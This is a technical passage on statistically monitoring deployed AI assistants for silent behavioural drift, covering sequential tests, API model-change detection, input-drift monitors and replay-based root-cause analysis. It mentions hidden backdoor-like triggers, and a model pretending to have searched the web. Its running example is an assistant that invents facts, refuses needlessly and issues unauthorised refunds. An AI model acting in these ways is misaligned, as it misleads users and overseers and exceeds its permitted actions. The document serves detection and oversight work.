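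Richter and colleagues' main experiments compare the distribution of one score at a time. A toxicity score wouldn't detect the support assistant's change from needless refusals to invented facts, since both are usually polite. But the method can take several scores at once, and a failure category is a simple case of this. A table with one value for each outcome can then replace the network. Suppose the table gives refusals +0.3, invented facts −0.4 and successes 0. If the old version refused a prompt and the new one answered it with an invented fact, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.3 − (−0.4) = 1.7. A prompt with the same outcome in both versions leaves the wealth unchanged.

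With the best possible table and versions that fail independently, detecting the change from month one to month two would take a little over 300 prompts, plus some for learning the table. The operator needs the new version and either the old version or its stored answers. This test compares the two versions directly, so it doesn't need an estimated baseline. It still averages over prompts, and Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

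### What breaks the guarantees

Conversations in a live stream depend on one another. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring refusals, hallucinations and similar behaviour with sequential alarms, but notes that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools create feedback loops. In the 2%-to-5% example, four invented facts in a row multiply the wealth by 2.5⁴ ≈ 39, so one customer who asks the same question four times could set off the alarm alone. The operator can avoid this by betting once per customer, for example on a randomly chosen conversation. The bets remain fair even without full independence, as long as the chance of a failure, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than the baseline rate.

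Weekly cycles violate that condition. Suppose the failure rate is 1.6% on weekdays and 3% at weekends, which averages 2% over the week. If the operator grades about 66 conversations a day, the gambler's expected wealth grows roughly sevenfold every weekend and shrinks on weekdays. CUSUM makes this worse because it replaces the money the gambler loses on weekdays. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends solve the problem if the cycle is regular.

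A more robust solution is to run the old and new versions side by side, sending each conversation to one of them at random with equal probability. Lindon and Malek borrow an example from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which two guns fire at a target at the same time so that gusts of wind affect both equally. If the two versions are equally reliable, the next failure is equally likely to come from either, even if the failure rate rises every weekend. The multinomial test can then use baseline shares of exactly 50% and 50%, or one pair of shares for each failure mode. This works well for the operator's own releases, but it can't be used to detect an unannounced update by the provider that affects both versions.

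Labels can also arrive late, and bad outcomes often arrive first. Suppose a conversation counts as a success if the customer doesn't come back within seven days. After one day, the only labels are failures, and a test that uses them immediately will raise an alarm. The operator has to wait the full seven days, then enter the conversations in their original order, which adds a week to every detection delay. Lindon and Malek describe the same problem with online purchases, where nobody records when a visitor decides not to buy.

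When human labels are scarce, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements them with AI-made labels and uses the human ones to correct the AI's average error. The method raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the baseline rate plus a tolerance. In a test on a small Qwen model, each step supplied one human label and 15 AI-made ones, and the questions became harder at step 200. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. A better AI labeller brought it forward to about 450. The gain is modest, partly because averaging over the whole deployment dilutes a late change, as in a betting test without restarts.

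### Many streams at once

An operator who tracks four failure modes in ten scenario types has 40 streams. If each has an average run length of one year, the operator will get a false alarm about every nine days. The correction is the same as for many slices in one batch. With a lifetime false-alarm budget of 5%, each stream's threshold rises from 20 to 800. Because evidence accumulates exponentially, detection time grows by a much smaller factor than the threshold. Detecting the rise from 2% to 5% takes about 410 conversations in that scenario type instead of 184.

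Alternatively, the operator can average the wealth of all 40 streams and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. A single stream would still need to reach about 800 to trigger the alarm alone, but several streams with moderate evidence can trigger it together. The average remains valid even if the streams depend on one another, as long as each bet is fair given the history of all the streams.

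Some large monitoring projects use a much cruder rule. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 commercial model services over more than four months. At the 5% level, these tests would have produced about 227 false alarms a day if nothing had changed. The project reported a change only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms, which left 37 reports. This rule may work well in practice, but it has no stated false-alarm rate, and it can miss a slow change that raises the recent average along with the statistic.

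## Signals that need no correct answers

Most of the tests so far use graded outputs, but in live use the correct answer often arrives late or never. A customer who is told about a returns policy that doesn't exist may learn the truth weeks later and never report it. Operators therefore also track signals they can measure immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, finds that monitoring relies heavily on these substitute signals, and that they are better at detecting visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

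The easiest signals to collect come from ordinary software monitoring, which tracks error rates, response times and whether the service is running. These signals catch an assistant that stops replying, but not one that gives wrong answers. Of the public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning this kind of monitoring would miss them. More specialised signals can show that the model, its outputs or users' requests have changed, or which answers an update is likely to break.

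### Detecting a change in the model itself

A company that rents a model through an API, a connection over which its software sends prompts and receives replies, can't inspect the model's weights. But a model picks each token from a list of probabilities, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones along with the reply. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and uses these logarithms rather than the token itself. Fine-tuning or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift the probabilities for any prompt.

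The numbers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, because they depend on which other requests the server is handling and which machine does the work. The test therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log probability over the repeats, and compares the averages $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a'_i$ from two periods across all *n* tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar a'_i|$$

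If three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 in one period and −0.45, −1.50 and −2.53 in the next, the mean absolute difference, *S*, is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03)/3 = 0.06. Shuffling the period labels shows how often noise alone would produce a value that large.

At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly test would cost $0.14 a year. The test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares whole replies, would cost $146, and asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour would cost $332.

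The study compared the three methods on five small open models, altered in 290 ways by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. It scored each method by its AUROC, here the chance that an altered copy produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and Gao and colleagues' test 0.670. The margins of error of the top two overlap, but tracking was much better at finding small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be removed. Tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less.

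This project tracked 189 live services and reported 37 suspected changes across 29 of them, or about one change per service every 14 months. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per service per year, while the 19 OpenAI services had none. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to get exactly the published weights. No provider confirmed a change. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text.

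The method's main limitation is access. Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. Access can also disappear, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 for requests through OpenRouter, which rules out one-token tests there.

Chauvin and colleagues need only the text of the reply. Their method relies on border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If the scores of two tokens differ by δ, a model running at temperature τ prefers the higher-scoring one with probability

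$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}$$

Suppose two tokens are tied for the highest score, and an update to the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and it would take about 300,000 replies to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises to 99.995%, so a handful of replies is enough. A prompt with a clear favourite can't reveal such an update at low temperature, because the model picks the same token before and after. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make many near-ties behave like exact ones.

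To find border inputs, the method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. If the model has changed, most of these prompts will get only one answer each.

With only three replies per prompt, a prompt that still has two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. With five such prompts, at least one will do this in 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues average the total variation distance over the prompts instead of reacting to any one of them, and on live services they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

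In tests on altered copies of nine open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that uses only text reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of 131 fairly cheap live services. In a separate run, they checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that on January 29 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. This match is the best confirmation of either method on a live service.

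Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so the operator has to find new ones after a real change. Leshin and colleagues avoid this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every service.

None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful. A single step of fine-tuning that no customer would notice can raise an alarm, and so can an upgrade to a better model. The absence of an alarm is also only weak evidence that nothing has changed. A test that sends "x" straight to the provider bypasses the operator's own system prompt, search index and tools, and a setting that makes the model stop writing sooner may leave the first token unchanged. An alarm does give the operator a reason to rerun the probe set that day instead of waiting until the end of the month.

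### Statistics of the outputs

Software can measure every reply, not just a graded sample: its length, whether it contains a refusal phrase, which tools the assistant called and whether the calls failed. Tracking reply length would have revealed the change in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers to the prime-number prompts were far shorter than before. Bajaj also recommends tracking how similar replies are to baseline replies and the age of the documents a search returns.

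Large volumes make these counts precise. If the support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, a fall in refusals from 4% to 2% is about 26 standard errors, so the operator would see it within days. But the fall would look like good news, because the refusal count doesn't include the invented facts and unauthorised actions that are rising at the same time. A count of refunds would be more useful. If 5% of conversations normally end in a refund, a rise to 6% from unauthorised refunds is about ten standard errors. A busy week for returns could produce the same rise, so someone still has to read some of the conversations.

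Diversity is another candidate. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a recommendation system that began to show people the same few kinds of content while its accuracy looked healthy. The paper gives no measurements from that system. It illustrates the problem with simulated data, five weeks of 100 outputs each:

| Week | Categories in use | Accuracy | Diversity | Normalised entropy |
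|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 |

Diversity here is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs. Pandey chose both the categories and the accuracy, so the table shows that diversity can collapse without affecting accuracy, but not how often this happens in practice. It also can't support Pandey's claim that falling entropy precedes a fall in accuracy by one or two evaluation cycles, because the simulated accuracy never really falls.

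Entropy measures how evenly the outputs spread over categories. The figures in the entropy column are consistent with dividing entropy by the maximum for the categories still in use. Eight equally common categories therefore get the same score as twenty, which is why the figure recovers in week 4. Dividing by the maximum for the original 20 categories would give a fall from about 0.97 to 0.32.

Pandey's other experiments also use simulated data. In one, a tool increasingly returns replies that have the right format but lack some of the content, such as an order lookup that omits the delivery date. The share of incomplete replies rises from 4% to 58%, while accuracy falls only from 0.87 to 0.84. This is one of the more practical signals because a program can check for empty fields without knowing the right answer. In another experiment, a risk model makes correct decisions, and its explanation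 lists location as the main reason. But removing location, a check that also needs no correct answers, changes the prediction by less than 4%.

A third simulates a five-step process in which the first step identifies a client with only 31% confidence. The other four steps accept this identification and average 87.5% confidence. The average over all five is 76%, which looks acceptable even though the later steps may concern the wrong person. Tracking the lowest confidence in the chain would reveal the weak step.

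Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, shows a similar problem in real models. Each of Şenol's test dialogues has 100 turns. At every turn, the user reports some events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and asks a question whose answer depends on everything so far. A program works out the exact answer. Averages for GPT-4o-mini over 30 dialogues changed as follows:

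| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: repeated samples give the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: successive steps don't contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability: repeated samples have similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Between turns 6 and 15, accuracy halved while consistency rose, so a monitor that tracked consistency would have recorded an improvement. Consistency did fall, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped. Consistency probably rose at first because a model that miscounts the crates early on then reasons sensibly from the wrong total, and does so in the same way each time.

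Harder questions did not cause the decline. In dialogues whose questions stayed easy, the three models tested scored 0.10–0.14 after turn 20 with the full history, and 0.82–0.86 when Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state. The models are fairly weak by current standards, only GPT-4o-mini has complete figures for consistency and stability, and the decline happens within a conversation rather than between two versions of a system. The experiment is still much better evidence than Pandey's simulation, because accuracy and the other statistics all come from real outputs.

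Şenol also tried standard change detectors such as CUSUM on these statistics, and none gave a reliable early warning across models. Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. Even a monitor that knew the right answers, and averaged accuracy over the last *W* turns of *m* conversations, could detect a drop δ with 80% probability only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1.645\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

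where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single result before and after the drop, and the false-alarm rate for one look is 5%. Starting from 80% accuracy with a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 points for one conversation, 10 points for six and 5 points for 18. An operator should therefore pool many conversations at the same turn, for example by comparing turn 30 this month with turn 30 last month. Pooling reduces noise, but it can't rescue a statistic that moves the wrong way. Şenol suggests asking the model the same question again without the history and comparing the two answers, which nobody has yet tested as a monitor.

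Statistics from inside a model can mislead in the same way. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a model's internal activations use, and developers usually treat a fall as a warning. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a model that overfitted to duplicated training data. Its loss on new text worsened by 75% while its effective rank rose far above the healthy level. It is safer to raise an alarm when any of these statistics moves in either direction, and then grade outputs to determine whether the change was good or bad.

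### Predicting which answers an update will break

Sheng and Lu tested several signals that could help an operator find the negative flips after an update without grading everything again. They used five updates of open models with 7–9 billion parameters. Some signals use only one version, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much less likely the old model would have been than the new model to write the new model's reply.

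The best signal depended on the task. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted negative flips with an AUROC of 0.82–0.85. On a hard set of mathematics problems, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same reply raised AUROC by about 0.06–0.09 over confidence alone for three of the five updates, and hardly at all for the other two. For one of those two (Qwen2 to Qwen2.5), comparing the versions' internal activations added 0.135, the largest gain on these problems. On programming, comparison signals often helped, but not reliably. On HumanEval, confidence did worse than guessing for a Gemma update (an AUROC of 0.42), and a comparison signal added at least 0.2. For a Mistral update, the same signals lowered AUROC by about 0.1. Each of these HumanEval results is based on only 10–17 flips, so some of the variation is noise. Combining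 several comparison signals rarely beat the best single one.

All these figures come from questions that the old version got right, and in live use nobody knows which those are. On the full set of MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.59–0.63, probably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong, and those can't be negative flips. The difference between the two versions' answer probabilities did better, at 0.67–0.77, but it mostly detects answers that have changed, including those that have changed for the better.

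Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Sending back a random 10% would catch about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and test | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught using a comparison signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, short programs | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% |

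Sending questions back also loses answers that only the new version gets right. With the comparison signals, accuracy rose clearly only in the Gemma case, by 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 problems. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

These signals require access to a model's internal probabilities, which most commercial APIs don't provide. An operator who hosts an open model could use these signals to decide which answers to grade first after an update. An AUROC of 0.6 or 0.7 is too low for automatic decisions, but a sample chosen this way would contain somewhat more failures than a random sample of the same size.

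### Changes in what users send

Input monitoring tests whether the requests to a system have changed and ignores its answers. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They condensed each image and the classifier's outputs into a list of numbers and compared these lists across periods using maximum mean discrepancy. The test detected a change after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, though with a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

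The inputs had therefore shifted without a measurable fall in performance. That result covers only the 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. A program extracted the correct labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect automatic labelling too, which could hide a real decline in performance.

The test's sensitivity varied in ways that Kore and colleagues couldn't explain. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a change when an extra 5% came from patients aged 18–35, but for patients over 65 it needed an extra 30%. With only 500 images, it didn't detect a change even when extra X-rays of men made up half of the sample.

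A later study, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), shows that a monitor can correctly detect a change in the data that doesn't affect a model's outputs. The study used classifiers that condense each X-ray into 1,024 numbers and calculate a few outputs from them. Because there are so few outputs, the numbers can change in about a thousand independent directions without affecting any of them. The researchers shifted the numbers in such a direction in six trials of different sizes. A monitor on the condensed numbers raised an alarm every time, while a monitor on the outputs never did, and the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places.

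They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or reducing the contrast. The monitor on the condensed numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor on the outputs in 52%. The best predictor of damage depended on the measure of damage. The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best predictor of errors in those probabilities, with less than half the error of assuming average damage. It did worse than that assumption at predicting damage to the classifier's ability to rank patients with a disease above those without it, for which a monitor on the condensed numbers did best. An operator who wants an alarm to indicate more unauthorised refunds therefore has to check it against unauthorised refunds, not accuracy in general.

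The same approach works for text. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software. The system converts each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, sorts the baseline messages into clusters, and compares the share of new messages in each cluster with the baseline share. In the paper's tests, more than about ten clusters added little sensitivity.

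If the clusters matched the support assistant's delivery questions and refund requests, the swap from 75% deliveries to 75% refunds would produce a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.19 bits. The assistant's behaviour stayed the same, yet unauthorised actions tripled. A shift in the inputs can therefore be harmful without any behavioural drift. It can also be harmless, as the X-ray classifier's AUROC suggests. In either case, the operator should update the traffic shares used to weight the graded sample.

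### Deciding when to grade more

Signals that need no correct answers are most useful for deciding which conversations to grade. The support assistant's operator, who can grade 2,000 conversations a month, might grade 1,600 chosen at random and hold the other 400 in reserve for cases the signals flag. The smaller random sample raises the standard error of the overall failure rate only from 0.61 to 0.68 percentage points.

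The reserve covers two investigations of 200 conversations each. If refund requests suddenly become more common, or replies to them get shorter, the operator grades 200 recent refund conversations and compares them with 200 from the baseline. That is usually enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%. An alarm from log probabilities or border inputs doesn't show which scenario type has changed, so it is better to rerun the probe set and use the reserve on whichever scenario looks worst.

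This budget also determines how sensitive the signals should be. With two investigations a month, the operator can accept perhaps one false alarm a month across all the signals, which leaves one investigation for a real change. To stay within that limit, forty counts would each have to average more than three years between false alarms. Most operators will do better with five or six signals related to failures they care about.

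The extra conversations need to stay out of the estimate of the overall failure rate, or receive lower weights, because they come from a scenario or week that an alarm picked out as unusual. Recording what each investigation finds is also useful. If reply length has set off six alarms in a year and graders found no rise in failures after any of them, the operator can raise the alarm threshold for reply length or stop using it as a signal.

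Kore and colleagues suggest that a hospital could pay for new labels only when a drift alarm goes off. This saves money, but the hospital would then miss any failure that disturbs none of the signals. The wrong totals in Şenol's dialogues came with stable wording and mostly consistent answers, and an invented returns policy can have the same length and tone as a real one. Only the 1,600 conversations graded at random would be likely to reveal such failures.

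## Finding where a change sits, what caused it and what to do

An alarm shows that the measurements have changed, but the assistant may be working exactly as before. The operator should first check whether a change in the grader or the logs explains the alarm, because this takes the least effort.

### Regrading the baseline

Suppose the support assistant's invented facts have risen from 20 to 50 per 2,000 conversations. The operator kept the baseline conversations, so today's grader can label them again. If it finds 21 invented facts in them, the grader has hardly changed. If it finds 45, the fair comparison is between 45 and 50, and most of the rise came from the grader. The relabelling has to include conversations first labelled as successes, as it does after a change to the codebook. Regrading old answers can't show how the grader treats a new style of answer, so someone should also read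 a few dozen of the new ones.

Faulty logs can also create an apparent change. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, ran an early-stage AI auditing system 220 times on synthetic company accounts. In every run, one monitor reported that the system had skipped documents. The system had processed all 10 real documents, but the test software had also counted hidden files that macOS creates and declared 20. For the support assistant, the operator can compare the number of logged conversations with an independent count, such as the provider's bill, and check whether any field is empty more often than before. If the log has begun to drop short conversations, and short ones are usually easy, the logged failure rate will rise even though nothing else has changed.

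### Separating the mix of requests from behaviour

Any change that remains comes from what customers ask, how the assistant responds, or both. If scenario type *s* has share $w_s$ and failure rate $r_s$ in the baseline, and $w'_s$ and $r'_s$ now, the change in the overall failure rate is

$$R' - R = \sum_s (w'_s - w_s)\,r_s \; + \; \sum_s w'_s\,(r'_s - r_s)$$

The sum on the left is the effect of the new mix at the old failure rates, and the sum on the right is the effect of the new failure rates on today's mix. Here is an example for unauthorised actions:

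| | Share, month one | Rate, month one | Share, month two | Rate, month two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 75% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Refund requests | 25% | 2% | 50% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 1.5% |

The mix contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points, and behaviour contributes 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 points. Restoring the assistant's old behaviour would remove only half of the rise.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. Weighting behaviour by month one's shares, as in the earlier formula for accuracy, gives 0.25 points for behaviour and 0.75 for the mix. Both versions are correct, but weighting by today's shares is more useful for choosing a fix because it shows how many failures the fix would prevent now.

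The calculation doesn't work when a scenario type appears in only one period. If the company launches a loyalty scheme in month two, there is no old failure rate for questions about it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by measuring changes in behaviour only on a shared mix of inputs that occur in both periods. It counts the differences between this shared mix and each period's own mix as changes in the inputs. Failures on loyalty questions then count as an effect of new inputs, although the operator still has to fix them.

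The behaviour term can also include changes in the requests, such as refund requests becoming harder. Finer scenario types reduce this problem, and replaying identical requests removes it.

### Finding the affected group with SHIFT

The operator can compare failure rates for each scenario type on the list, but the change may affect a group that isn't listed. SHIFT, Singh and colleagues' method, can search for such groups in tabular data such as hospital records. The user sets the minimum group size ε, as a share of the data, and the tolerance τ, the smallest rise in errors that would matter.

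Let $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ be the expected error rates on inputs with features *x* in the old and new periods. For every group *A* that makes up at least ε of the data in both periods, the first stage tests whether

$$E_1[Z_0 \mid A] - E_0[Z_0 \mid A] \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid A] \le \tau$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the old and new inputs. If the left-hand inequality fails, a different mix of inputs has raised errors in some group by more than τ. If the right-hand one fails, errors have risen by more than τ on the same kinds of input.

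Nobody can test every possible group, so SHIFT uses part of the data to choose one. To look for changes on the same kinds of input, it fits models of $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ and selects all inputs for which the predicted rise exceeds τ. It then tests this group on held-out data, so the search doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate.

SHIFT looks for the largest difference within a group so that averaging doesn't dilute the harm, as it did with gift cards. But very small groups often have extreme averages by chance, which is one reason for the minimum size. Singh and colleagues recommend that the smallest group contain at least 100 records. Gift cards make up 2% of conversations, so they would need an ε of 2% and at least 5,000 conversations in each period. Singh and colleagues used an ε of 5% in their experiments.

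If the first stage finds a problem, the second stage looks for the variables that explain it. For each candidate set of variables, SHIFT estimates what the errors would have been if only those variables had shifted. For example, to explain a change on the same kinds of input, it predicts the new outcomes using only those variables and the outcome's old probability. It then tests whether the actual errors exceed this estimate by more than τ in any group. Variables that the test doesn't rule out are possible explanations, and with little data it rules out very few.

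In one simulation, a change affected 7.8% of inputs and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected it in 56% of trials, compared with 26% for a test of conditional independence and 6% for maximum mean discrepancy. In another simulation, where the inputs themselves shifted, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of trials and maximum mean discrepancy detected it in 46%. SHIFT recovered the affected group with 74% accuracy in the first simulation but only 42% in the second, so the group it reports is a rough guide to where to start reading.

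Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to two real models that had been moved to new locations. A model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy when it moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. The drop was 19.4 points in a group that made up half of Louisiana's data and included many unemployed people. Shifts in demographic variables were enough to explain the drop.

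The other model predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits most strongly for both kinds of shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently. After they corrected this, the effect of the input shift was no longer significant. Part of the apparent decline therefore came from a data fault, so it is worth checking the logs again after SHIFT flags a variable.

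SHIFT has to be adapted in several ways for a free-text assistant. It assumes that the predictive model stays the same, so a rise in errors on the same inputs means that the world has changed, but a support assistant can itself change. The tests still work if the outcome is whether the grader marked a particular failure, and the operator can run them once for each serious failure mode. The variables have to describe the request, for example its scenario type, its language, the length of the customer's first message and whether the customer wants to change an earlier order. Reply length and the number of turns should be left out, because a change in the assistant can alter them too.

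The first stage can use numerical summaries of text instead of named variables. Singh and colleagues tried this with a classifier of toxic comments that was 1.3 points less accurate on comments mentioning women than on others. Using SHIFT, they found evidence that a different mix of comments had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in at least one group. The second stage couldn't use the 768 numbers describing each comment because they had no names, so the researchers read the comments with GPT-4o's help and found more discussion of politics, race and identity in the affected group.

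### Replaying requests to find the cause

SHIFT might show that refund requests in Spanish now produce more invented facts, but not whether the model, the system prompt or the search index caused the increase. To find out, the operator replays the same stored requests on the old and new configurations, then undoes one change at a time.

Finding the cause of a change in behaviour requires a record of what changed in the system. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends a manifest for every release that lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tool definitions and grading instructions. When a provider retires a model and forces customers onto a new one, Song treats that as a release too. If the old model is no longer available, the operator can only compare the new model's answers with stored answers from the old one.

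A replay also has to reproduce known behaviour before anyone relies on it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. Their largest error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

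To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The support assistant's operator can run the same check by replaying baseline requests on the old configuration. If the replay doesn't reproduce the known failure rate, it isn't copying the live service accurately.

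A rerun can match the original run's results and still be missing part of its state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs of an AI agent. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the text of login tokens, and 66 runs matched without the reset if printed output was ignored. But after one rerun that passed every check, the same password-reset request wrote different data because the generator was in a different state.

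Tool calls are harder to replay, because a test must not issue real refunds. The operator can supply recorded tool results instead, which also keeps what the tools return constant. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that a replay against live systems can differ because the world has changed. Song recommends matching each recorded result to the request that produced it, because playing results back in a fixed order would cause a false failure when two lookups harmlessly switch order.

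If the new version makes a tool request that was never recorded, there is no stored result to return. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the missing tool results for coding tasks, with access to the original conversation, the code, past tool results and read-only network services. A model trying to identify the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked that access, the figure was 11.6%.

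After two runs of a long task first differ, they diverge for many reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore keeps everything before one decision fixed, changes only what the model sees at that point, and compares repeated samples of the next action. This isolates the cause of one bad decision, but the operator still needs complete runs to learn whether that decision affected the outcome.

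Replaying only the failed requests would exaggerate the benefit of undoing a change, because some would succeed on a second try anyway. A request that fails one time in five, for example, will usually succeed when rerun, whether or not the change is undone. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset of agent failures in which rerunning without any changes fixed 6.9%. The operator should therefore replay a random sample that includes successes, both with the change undone and with it still in place.

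### When several changes overlap

Suppose a release changed both the model and the system prompt, and the operator replays 1,000 requests on each combination. The number of invented facts might be:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 14 |
| New model | 15 | 40 |

Adding either change alone to the old configuration produces only 4 or 5 more failures, which could easily be chance. Adding both produces 30 more. Undoing either one then removes about 25, so the increase can't be attributed to one change alone.

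The Shapley value divides the rise between the changes by averaging each one's effect over the possible orders of making them. The new model adds 5 failures if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, an average of 15.5. The new prompt's average is 14.5, and the two add up to 30. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values this way for interacting steps in an agent's run. For a quick repair, though, it is more useful to know that undoing the prompt change alone would be enough.

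Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 configurations. A smaller plan runs the stored requests on 22: the unmodified old and new configurations, the new one with each change undone separately, and the old one with each change added separately. Undoing changes reveals pairs that do harm only together, as in the table. Adding them reveals faults that each do the full damage alone. Undoing either fault would not reveal them, because the other would still do the damage. The same method works within a system prompt. Anthropic, for example, found a harmful length limit in Claude Code's prompt by removing lines from it.

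Overlapping changes are also hard to recognise in live traffic. The three faults behind the Claude Code complaints affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made one of the faults hard to reproduce.

A staged rollout reduces this confusion by giving the new release to a random share of customers first. Customers with and without the release are then exposed to the same outside events, as they are when two versions run side by side. If two releases have to overlap, the operator can assign each at random, independently of the other. This creates four groups, which correspond to the four cells of the table.

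The rollout has to include a large enough share of customers to detect a rise in failures reasonably quickly. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and 5% involve refunds, a rollout to 5% of customers produces about 250 refund conversations a month. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% requires about 430 refund conversations in each group, which would take about seven weeks to collect. A 20% rollout would take about two weeks, but would expose four times as many customers to the change at once.

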